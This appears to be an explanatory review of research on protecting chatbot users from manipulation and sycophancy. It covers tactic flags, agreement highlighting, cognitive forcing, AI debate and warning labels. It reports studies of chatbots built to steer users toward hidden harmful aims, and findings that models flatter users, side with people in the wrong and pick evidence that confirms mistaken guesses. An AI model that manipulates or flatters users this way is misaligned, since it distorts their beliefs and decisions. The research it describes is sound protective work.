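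Participants preferred to see the three broad types of pressure first and open the details only when they wanted them. They also wanted each explanation attached to the sentence it was about. The compulsory notice had sometimes appeared before they finished reading the reply that triggered it, so the researchers delayed it. Some participants wanted earlier or more urgent warnings, but most wanted to continue without repeated interruptions. The final design interrupts only once.

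The interviews also led the researchers to make the chatbot subtler for the main trial. The early version manipulated people so obviously that they didn't need the flags and had little reason to open them. The change was sensible, since subtle manipulation is the kind people need help with, but it also means that the trial tested flags where they were likely to help most.

The 12 participants came from the researchers' own networks, were between 22 and 35, and all had or were studying for a degree. Their preferences are a reasonable basis for a first design, though older or less educated users might want something different.

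### What the trial found

The main trial had 488 American participants, who all talked to the same kind of manipulative chatbot. DISARM cut the average shift towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). They found no sign that the difference varied across the eight topics, although some topics had few participants.

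The effect size was d = 0.50, meaning the groups' averages were half a standard deviation apart. If the shifts in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw flags would have moved less towards the chatbot's aim than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 64% of the time. That's a large effect for a few labels on a screen, but the groups still overlapped a lot.

Participants also rated their confidence in their beliefs, which rose by 11.2 points without flags and 10.7 with them. That is no real difference, so the flags didn't make people less sure of what they thought. Confidence may have risen partly because the researchers had steered people towards topics on which their confidence was low, and low ratings tend to rise when measured again.

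DISARM had a large effect on what people thought of the chatbot, as these ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| Rating after the conversation | Without flags | With flags | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
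| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The low ethics rating is unsurprising, since people had just watched an interface label the chatbot as manipulative. Their plans to act on the advice matter more but changed less. Some people seem to have concluded that the chatbot was untrustworthy and still intended to do part of what it recommended. The labels may have failed to protect them, or they may have picked out the good parts of the advice. The trial didn't separate good advice from bad, so we can't tell which.

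Smith and colleagues then told all participants that the chatbot had been manipulating them and revealed its hidden aim. Among people who had not seen flags, the average intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, which was still higher than the flagged group's rating both before the reveal (3.23) and after it (2.81). Learning the truth after the conversation did not fully undo the chatbot's influence. This is some of the best evidence for stepping in earlier, although a more thorough debrief might have closed the gap.

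The researchers also studied how people in the flagged group replied to the chatbot. They sorted all 1,927 of the group's messages into 16 strategies within five broader categories. A message could belong to more than one.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | Thanking the chatbot for a helpful idea |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | Asking for citations |
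| Redirected the chatbot | 24.0% | Asking what the other options were |
| Expressed a feeling | 7.0% | Voicing disbelief or unease |
| Confronted its motives | 4.6% | Asking whether it was being manipulative |

The 40.5% in the first row may include messages people sent before they saw any flag, so it doesn't show how often they ignored the flags. The notice appeared only after the third reply, and people sent about eight messages each, so up to 37% of the messages came before any flag. The researchers also didn't code the conversations of people without DISARM, so we can't tell whether the flags made anyone push back more.

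People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). People who expressed disbelief or discomfort tended to move less (−0.22), as did those who argued with the content (−0.13). Confronting the chatbot about its motives had no clear relationship with the direction of the shift. These correlations are weak, and the causation could easily run the other way, because someone the chatbot isn't persuading has more reason to argue with it.

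### Perfect flags on a harmful chatbot

Every chatbot in the trial tried to lead its user towards something harmful, so a person who rejected everything after the first flag would have counted as well protected. Researchers would have to include an honest chatbot and some mistaken flags to find out whether flags improve people's judgement or just make them suspicious. In one sign of wider suspicion, the flagged group's agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while the other group's barely changed (4.60 to 4.54).

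The trial also had no group that saw only a warning. DISARM's compulsory notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure reduced persuasion by nearly seven points using only a card and a banner. The notice might therefore account for much of DISARM's 12-point effect, and the tags, highlights and summary might add little. The two trials used different chatbots, topics and people, so we can't estimate how much the flags added by subtracting one result from the other.

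An analysis by Shen and colleagues gives another reason to question the tags. They had GPT-4o score 1,035 conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, then compared the nine resulting scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was did better, at 0.14. Conversations full of recognisable tactics often changed nobody's mind, while subtler ones sometimes did.

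If tactics are such a poor guide to influence, highlighting them may not show people the sentences that are changing their minds. Flags could still work by reminding people that the chatbot has an aim. DISARM also describes the aim, and Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hidden incentive alone influenced people almost as much as a hidden incentive combined with explicit psychological tactics.

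DISARM's flags were also based on unrealistically good information. The chatbot wrote down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface read them from that plan. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the value of flags separately from the accuracy of a detector. An independent browser tool would have only the text of the conversation, and their pilot of a classifier that used only that text failed. The 78% is best understood as what flags might achieve if somebody solves the detection problem.

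Finally, participants rated their beliefs right after using an interface that had pointed out manipulation for several minutes. Some may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist persuasion and answered accordingly. Studies of upfront warnings share this weakness, but DISARM's message was much more obvious.

### Marking agreement that adds nothing

Flagging tactics suits a chatbot with something to sell. Sycophancy is harder to flag because there may be no hidden aim to expose. If the saver says they plan to put everything into one cryptocurrency and the chatbot calls the plan visionary, DISARM could tag the flattery. But the chatbot might endorse the plan without flattery, by calmly saying that it makes sense for someone of the saver's age.

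Agreement highlighting would mark any passage in which the AI endorses the user's view without adding evidence for it. The interface might shade the passage and attach a note such as "This agrees with you but gives no new reason." This is meant to stop people from treating the AI's approval as a second opinion.

The value of a second opinion depends on how likely the adviser would have been to disagree if you were wrong. Suppose the saver thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is sound. The AI agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. By Bayes' rule, once it has agreed:

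chance the plan is sound = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 63%

The agreement justifies a rise of only three points. Now suppose the saver wrongly believes that the AI would agree with a bad plan just 30% of the time:

chance the plan is sound = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 82%

The saver reasoned correctly both times, and the whole 19-point gap comes from misjudging how easily the AI agrees. The gap widens if the saver asks twice more in different words and counts each "yes" as fresh evidence, which raises their confidence to 93% and then 98%. Even if the three answers were independent, they would justify only 68%.

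Disagreement from the same AI would be much more informative. It disagrees with 10% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones, so an objection should lower the saver's confidence in the plan from 60% to 43%. An interface for an agreeable AI might therefore be more useful if it also highlighted the AI's rare objections.

The calculation also shows when highlighting could do harm. If the AI really did agree with only 30% of bad plans, a saver who learned to ignore its approval would stay 60% confident in a plan when they should be 82% confident. Whether to discount an AI's agreement depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong, which a single reply can't show. A running count, such as "agreed with you in 9 of 10 replies", might help more than highlighting one sentence, although it would need a comparison with how often users are right.

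Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, examine a less obvious case, in which the AI does offer evidence but picks it to fit what the user already thinks. In their model, a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and has a degree of belief in each possible hypothesis h, written p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the AI. An unbiased AI would respond with an example drawn from the real world, but the sycophantic AI responds with an example, d₁, of the sort that would turn up if the user's hypothesis were true. The user assumes d₁ was drawn from the real world and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

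Averaging over all the guesses a user might make and all the examples they might get back, Batista and Griffiths show that:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, beliefs don't change, because users choose guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the AI chooses examples to match the guesses, so each kind of example appears as often as users already expected. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess and becomes more confident in it. If six out of ten people guess correctly, all ten will be more confident after a long conversation with this AI, but still only six will be right.

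Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were, and it gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

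When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot had no special instructions about how to choose them. Confidence fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences, which repeatedly contradicted people's guesses, and rose by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was about as misleading as a version instructed to confirm each guess. With that version, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

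In another version, the chatbot praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. 11.8% of people found the rule, so praise did no more harm than the ordinary chatbot's behaviour. The damage seems to come from which examples people see, which is a problem for agreement highlighting. A tool that searched for empty approval would not mark an example like 8-10-12, because the example is true and looks like evidence.

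Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated perfectly rational users who began undecided on a yes-or-no question and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some rounds the chatbot reported a fact at random, and in others it chose whatever best supported the user's latest opinion. They counted how often users became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

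Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who judged how sycophantic it was from its replies, made this mistake much less often than those who didn't. Highlighting could give real people some of the same information. But even these simulated users remained at risk, and they did worse against a chatbot limited to true facts than against one that could invent them, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to spot than invention. Real people are likely to do worse than the simulated users did.

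No published experiment appears to have shown users agreement highlighting. AI Watchdog comes closest, but its alerts cover four other patterns besides sycophancy, so it didn't test marking agreement by itself. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested general labels that didn't mark particular replies. The case for highlighting therefore rests on the arithmetic, a puzzle about numbers, a simulation, and Bo and colleagues' evidence that people miss sycophancy when nobody points it out.

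Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by putting the user's question to the same model with and without the conversation history, then comparing the answers. If the model supports the saver's plan only when the history shows how keen the saver is, the support is probably sycophantic. This method wouldn't catch a model that flatters everyone. The researchers offer it as an idea for future designs and haven't tried it on users.

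### When flags persuade people to stay

Smith and colleagues worry that their interface could become a "protective honeypot". Someone who sees flags under manipulative replies may think the tool has the problem under control and keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. They may also assume that someone has checked the replies without a flag.

A protection that works in each conversation can still fail overall if it keeps people coming back. If the 3.3-point shift with flags added up across conversations, someone who had five would move 16.5 points, more than the 15.3 points of someone who had one unprotected conversation and never returned. Real shifts probably don't add up so neatly.

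The chatbot's behaviour could add to the false sense of safety. It eased off when users resisted, so a saver who objected to talk of a closing opportunity might see it drop the subject and feel they had won. They would not know that it was still pursuing the same aim and could try another tactic two replies later.

The trial can't show whether any of this happens, because every participant had to send at least seven messages. That requirement might also have hidden a benefit, since some people who saw the first notice would surely have closed the window if they could. Smith and colleagues want future studies to let people leave at any time and to record when and why they do.

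They also propose that interfaces respond more strongly as manipulation continues. A single flag might prompt the saver to reread a phrase. After several, the interface could suggest starting a new conversation, switching to another assistant or asking a person. If a tool can read the chatbot's plan, as DISARM could, they suggest using it to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it.

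## The case for making people think: counterarguments, questions and friction

Warnings and flags give people information that they can ignore. People noticed Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity label, but their views shifted just as much, and those who tested the DISARM prototype rarely used its list of tactics. The alternative is friction, meaning a delay, limit or extra step designed to make users do some of the reasoning themselves.

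Suppose the saver's interface holds back each recommendation until they type how much money they could afford to lose. If they type $500 and the chatbot then suggests putting $3,000 into the volatile fund, the saver can see that the suggestion exceeds their limit without anyone pointing it out. Researchers call this kind of friction cognitive forcing because it makes people think for themselves before they accept advice.

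The $500 the saver typed would have been equally useful whether the chatbot's $3,000 came from a hidden sales target, a tendency to please or an honest mistake, so the interface didn't need to detect manipulation. A browser or an employer could add this step to any chatbot, without the detector that a flag requires or the honest operator that an intent disclosure requires. Ibrahim and colleagues include small obstacles, such as an extra click, in their proposals for reducing overreliance because they slow people down at critical decision points.

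### Three ways of delaying advice

Doctors used cognitive forcing before AI designers did. Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis all guard against settling too quickly on a familiar answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely evaluate each recommendation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice. Explanations can then backfire, since people may treat the mere presence of one as a sign of competence.

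Their experiment predates today's chatbots. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the advice immediately, and another group had no AI. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

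| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice on the whole decision | – | 30% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when people chose an ingredient, but the fall from 30% to 26% on the whole decision was not significant. When people saw wrong advice immediately, their accuracy on the first choice was 41 percentage points lower than with no AI. The forcing designs recovered only 19 of those points.

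Across all the meals, people with forcing designs were about as accurate as people who saw the advice immediately (57% against 56% on the first choice). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right.

Buçinca and colleagues are often cited for a stronger claim than their data support, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another in protection or ratings. People rated them, as a group, as more complex than the immediate designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were almost as keen to use them (3.62 against 3.78, not a significant difference). The evidence of a trade-off is a correlation, in which people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that effective friction is unpleasant, but it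 could also mean that trusting people follow bad advice whatever the design.

The researchers also compared the benefits for people high and low in need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. On the easier first choice, both groups gained about equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the benefits were unequal mainly where the task was hardest.

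Other evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. If that pattern is general, forcing is least effective for the people most likely to accept what a chatbot tells them.

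### Questioning an AI's plan

A chatbot's reply usually contains much more to check than one ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They had 214 people review five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each piece, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

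After giving a first impression, one group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed to include it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

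Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance and didn't add to people's mental workload. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who did the what-if exercise (p = 0.008), though the effect was small. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked the button. The experiment is therefore evidence that one forced exercise works better than another, but much weaker evidence that either works better than no exercise.

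An appendix seems to contradict even the first of those results. After adjusting for the tasks and for people's traits, the researchers estimated accuracy at 52% with neither exercise, 58% with the what-if exercise, 42% with both and 33% with the assumptions exercise. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the recommended assumptions exercise made people less accurate.

Most likely, the statistical model was predicting mistakes and the researchers read its output as correct answers. The model's output puts the four groups in the exact reverse of their order in the raw data. It also has people being more accurate on flawed work, when in the raw data they were less accurate. If this explanation is right, 33% is an error rate and the exercise helped. Even then, its advantage over no exercise was significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.002) but not after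 (p = 0.33).

People's impressions did not indicate which exercise worked. Those who did both exercises gave them higher ratings for helpfulness than those who did only one, but were no better at judging the work.

Interviews with 12 other people show more clearly how forcing can help. The exercises often led people to go back to source material they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. Looking for assumptions led them to notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material.

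### Who supplies the other side

The designs in the 2021 experiment made people ask, choose or wait, and left them to come up with any doubts about the AI themselves. Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment as making people consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of its designs did that. A counterargument prompt raises doubts directly, and designers can choose who has to come up with them.

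In the simplest version, users come up with the counterarguments. For example, a saver considering a volatile fund might have to type one reason it could be a bad investment before reading on. Like a forewarning, this relies on people having objections of their own, and the saver may have none.

There is little direct evidence for this version. The what-if exercise, which is similar, worked no better than clicking a button. Writing rebuttals did not clearly protect participants in the MindFort study, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues detected no benefit from requiring a written response to AI Watchdog's warnings.

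Alternatively, the interface can supply the objection. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing them only when users' trust in the AI was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%, depending on the task. Showing them every time helped less. In one task, people who always saw the explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them, perhaps because they had stopped reading the explanations closely.

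This result qualifies the claim that friction needs no judgement about the AI. An interface that interrupts selectively has to estimate when a user trusts the AI too much, though it still doesn't have to detect manipulation.

The objection also needs factual substance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes follow-up work on chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. The conversations worked when the chatbot answered a person's reasons with factual evidence, but the effect disappeared when it tried to persuade them without evidence. A standard line under every reply, such as "Some experts may disagree", would probably do little for the saver, who would need to read how far the fund fell in its worst year.

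A second AI could provide counterarguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either hearing from one AI adviser or following a debate between two AIs on opposite sides. The researchers recruited both people who held mainstream scientific views and people who were sceptical of them.

People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser (the correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41, compared with 0.20). They were also less likely to abandon a correct belief, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

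A single adviser tended to harden people's views. They often became surer when it agreed with them, whether or not they were right, and often resisted when it disagreed. The debate most helped people who began with mainstream views. Sceptics, who started further from the evidence, gained less, and the debate mainly reduced their overconfidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides similar evidence that debate helps people correct their judgments. Weaker AI judges did not show the same benefit, which is a reason to test these designs on real people and not only on simulated users.

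An AI may also be better suited to this role than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on devil's advocates, people a group appoints to challenge its opinion. They often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and their colleagues may come to dislike them. An AI has no social standing to lose. In one reviewed experiment, an AI devil's advocate improved a group's risk predictions under some conditions.

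A second AI could be the most useful of these designs for the saver, because it can supply facts the saver lacks. But someone independent has to run it. A company that earns a commission on the fund could train its own chatbot to challenge users, but it would have little reason to make the challenges good.

People may also come to depend on the AI's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* followed 67 people for a month. Discussing news items with an AI raised their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their accuracy without help had fallen by 15.3%. This decline is one of the better arguments for making people do some of the reasoning themselves.

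How an AI presents its reasoning may also matter. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that start from the mistake a person is likely to make. In an ordinary explanation, the AI would tell the saver why an index fund is sensible, while in a contrastive one it would explain why the index fund is better than the fund with last year's highest return, which the saver was probably considering. In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide without help more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate.

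### Advice in the form of a question

An interface can also turn its explanation into a question and leave the conclusion to the user. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-generated questions with ordinary AI explanations and no feedback in an experiment where 204 people judged whether statements were logically sound. People were best at spotting the flawed statements when they got questions. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check other sources more.

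One of the statements was that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing. The question version asked whether one aggressive player meant that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* reports that half of the participants accepted the argument as a statement, while 70% spotted the flaw when it was a question. If those figures are right, the question raised the share who spotted the flaw by about 20 percentage points, though this is one example and not the result of the whole experiment.

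The question works partly because it tells readers what is wrong with the argument, which is that it generalizes from one player to all players. To write it, the AI first had to identify that flaw. This design therefore loses the main advantage of cognitive forcing, which is that the interface needn't evaluate the advice. If a manipulative chatbot wrote the questions itself, it could use them to pressure the saver, for example by asking whether they could really afford to miss out.

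These questions also differ from the clarifying questions chatbots already ask, a distinction made in *Is That Clear?* (2026). A clarifying question such as "How long do you plan to invest for?" collects a preference before the answer arrives and doesn't prompt the user to examine the answer. An interface could also leave the final answer for the user to work out, which reduced overreliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) but took people longer.

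Accuracy prompts are only reminders, so they demand much less. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand developed them for social media, on the theory that people care about accuracy but get distracted by other things, such as whether a headline will amuse their friends. In 2022 they pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group.

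Other researchers have questioned how reliable the effect is. In a 2021 replication of one of the early experiments, Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden found no effect in their first 701 participants, but a small one after they expanded the sample to 1,583. Roozenbeek and van der Linden are known for prebunking, a rival method, while the pooled analysis came from the group that promotes accuracy prompts. Both sets of results are consistent with a real but small effect.

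Training and accuracy prompts may work best together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which training people to recognise emotional manipulation helped them identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when the training came with an accuracy prompt. One interpretation is that the training gives people a skill and the prompt reminds them to use it.

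It's unclear how much of this carries over to a chatbot. Sharing a headline is different from believing it, and the saver asked about investing because they want a good answer, so they aren't distracted from the truth like someone scrolling through a feed. A reminder to care about accuracy might help more against flattery, when someone who enjoys hearing that their plan is bold could forget to ask whether it's sound.

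### Six obstacles in a chat window

Most of the designs so far interrupt a single decision. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (August 2026) tested friction that applies to every exchange. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six frictions. They rated how much each paragraph felt like their own, and later tried to recall what they had written.

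| Friction | What it required of the user | Rise in ownership (five-point scale) | Better recall than with the ordinary chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Work from questions, because the chatbot gave no answers | 2.25 | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply half as long | 1.92 | Yes |
| Less is More | Build the text from one-sentence replies | 1.38 | Yes |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes |
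| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot gave its own | 1.04 | No clear difference |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | 1.00 | Yes |

When people wrote with the ordinary chatbot, they rated their ownership of the text at 2.00 out of 5 and recalled 38% of it. Recall rose to about 78% with Elenchus, close to the 88% for text they wrote without AI.

All six frictions increased workload and frustration. People took an average of 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. With every friction, they took longer on average than they did writing without AI. The paragraphs were short and required no research, so the frictions compared worse with unaided writing than they would on a task people couldn't easily do by themselves. Still, people who find the safe version of a tool slower than no tool will probably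 switch to the unsafe version.

People also found ways around the obstacles. One met Think Multiplier's word count by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With the designs that hid the chatbot's text, people asked for shorter answers they could take in before the text disappeared, and one gave up on it and wrote the paragraph themselves.

Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people's beliefs changed, and the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, so their results can't show that friction protects people from undue influence. Stronger ownership might even be a bad sign. If the saver types a hundred words about their hopes for the future and the chatbot uses them to argue for the volatile fund, the saver may defend the plan more firmly because it feels like their own.

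### Where the effort goes

Making a conversation harder only helps if people spend the added effort on the question they are trying to answer. One participant in Chen and Gero's study found the questions in Elenchus helpful for deciding what to think about. But when Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal hid the text, the same participant said they had to think about coping with the sudden loss of information instead of their ideas.

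People can hold down four keys or type a row of letters without thinking about the subject. It's harder to name a hidden assumption in a plan without looking at the plan, although people could pick an answer at random.

The timing of the delay may also matter. Chen and Gero rejected designs with long waits because the waits felt punitive, but the 30-second wait in the 2021 experiment was one of the designs that reduced overreliance. People in that experiment saw the photograph but no advice during the wait, so they could form their own view of the meal. Timer Lockout interrupted people after the answer had arrived, when the obvious thing to do was to get the answer back.

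People also need to be able to answer the question with reasonable effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The saver can look up how much the fund lost in its worst year, but if the interface required them to assess the quality of the fund's management, they would probably type whatever let them continue.

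A question that helps at one point can be a nuisance at another. One participant had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, so questions about the argument got in the way. Several participants wanted to be able to switch frictions on and off. That control might suit a student who wants to learn, but it's a poor defence against undue influence, because someone enjoying a chatbot's praise has little reason to switch on something that interrupts it.

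Sycophancy is also a problem for designs that make people commit to an answer first, because the commitment gives the chatbot something to agree with. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, participants stated a guess in every round, much as a forcing design would require. The ordinary chatbot then supplied examples that fitted the guess, and thinking first didn't protect participants from this selective evidence.

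In this case, a better forced step would make people look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Someone who thought the rule was "numbers that go up by two" would have to test a sequence such as 2-8-10, which breaks that rule but fits the real one.

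## The case that warnings and flags are not enough

Warnings, flags and forced questions all leave the chatbot as it is and rely on the user to resist its influence. Some researchers doubt that this is enough, because people can know that a chatbot is influencing them and still come to believe what it encourages. These researchers would rather change what the chatbot writes.

The best evidence for this view concerns sycophancy. Warnings seem to work by prompting people to argue back. A warned user can do that with a sales pitch, but when a chatbot agrees with everything the user says, they would have to argue against their own views.

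### What flattering advice does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight turns, people with the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted their chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

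Some of that difference comes from the disapproval, since the experiment had no neutral adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In another of their experiments, people read advice about an imagined conflict. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but their judgement of who was right shifted about as much either way. Cheng and colleagues still thought that teaching users about sycophancy might help, as inoculation had helped against misinformation.

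### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Four of the same researchers then helped to test warnings directly. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others had one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

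- **AI label:** the chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- **Sycophancy warning:** the chatbot is an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Warning with harms:** the same text, plus a statement that this has been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
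|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

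The AI label had no significant effect on any outcome. Both warnings significantly changed the four outcomes that concern the chatbot, but neither significantly changed the two that concern the user's own conflict. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection, because people become warier of the chatbot without becoming less susceptible to it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only one of the two effects is statistically significant, but they are nearly the same size.

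Before collecting data, the researchers had also set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would count a warning as ineffective only if its confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. For willingness to repair the conflict, the warning with harms counted as ineffective because its interval allowed a benefit of at most 0.09. The shorter warning narrowly missed that standard, with an upper limit of 0.17. For feeling in the right, the upper limits were 0.19 and 0.20, so either warning may have helped a little.

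But the warnings probably had a small effect at most. The confidence interval in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment implies that people's ratings of how right they were had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would therefore be about 0.15 points, or one-seventh of the 1.03-point difference between the endorsing and disapproving chatbots. Even an effect of 0.20 would be less than a third of that difference. The calculation is rough because it combines two groups of participants, but by this estimate these warnings were much less effective than the ones that roughly halved political persuasion.

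Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest three explanations. The first is that warnings change what people think of a chatbot, while sycophancy works by making them feel understood and validated. Neither warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt, which fits this explanation. They also cite older work showing that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere.

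The second explanation is that people accept the warning in general but don't apply it to themselves. Someone who left a friend out of a trip might agree that chatbots flatter users and still think this one had simply understood the situation. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but one way to do so would be to put DISARM-style flags on particular replies.

Third, a warning may make people feel that they understand the system and can safely rely on it. This seems the least likely of the three. If it were the main effect, warned people should have felt more in the right than unwarned people, but the estimates point slightly the other way.

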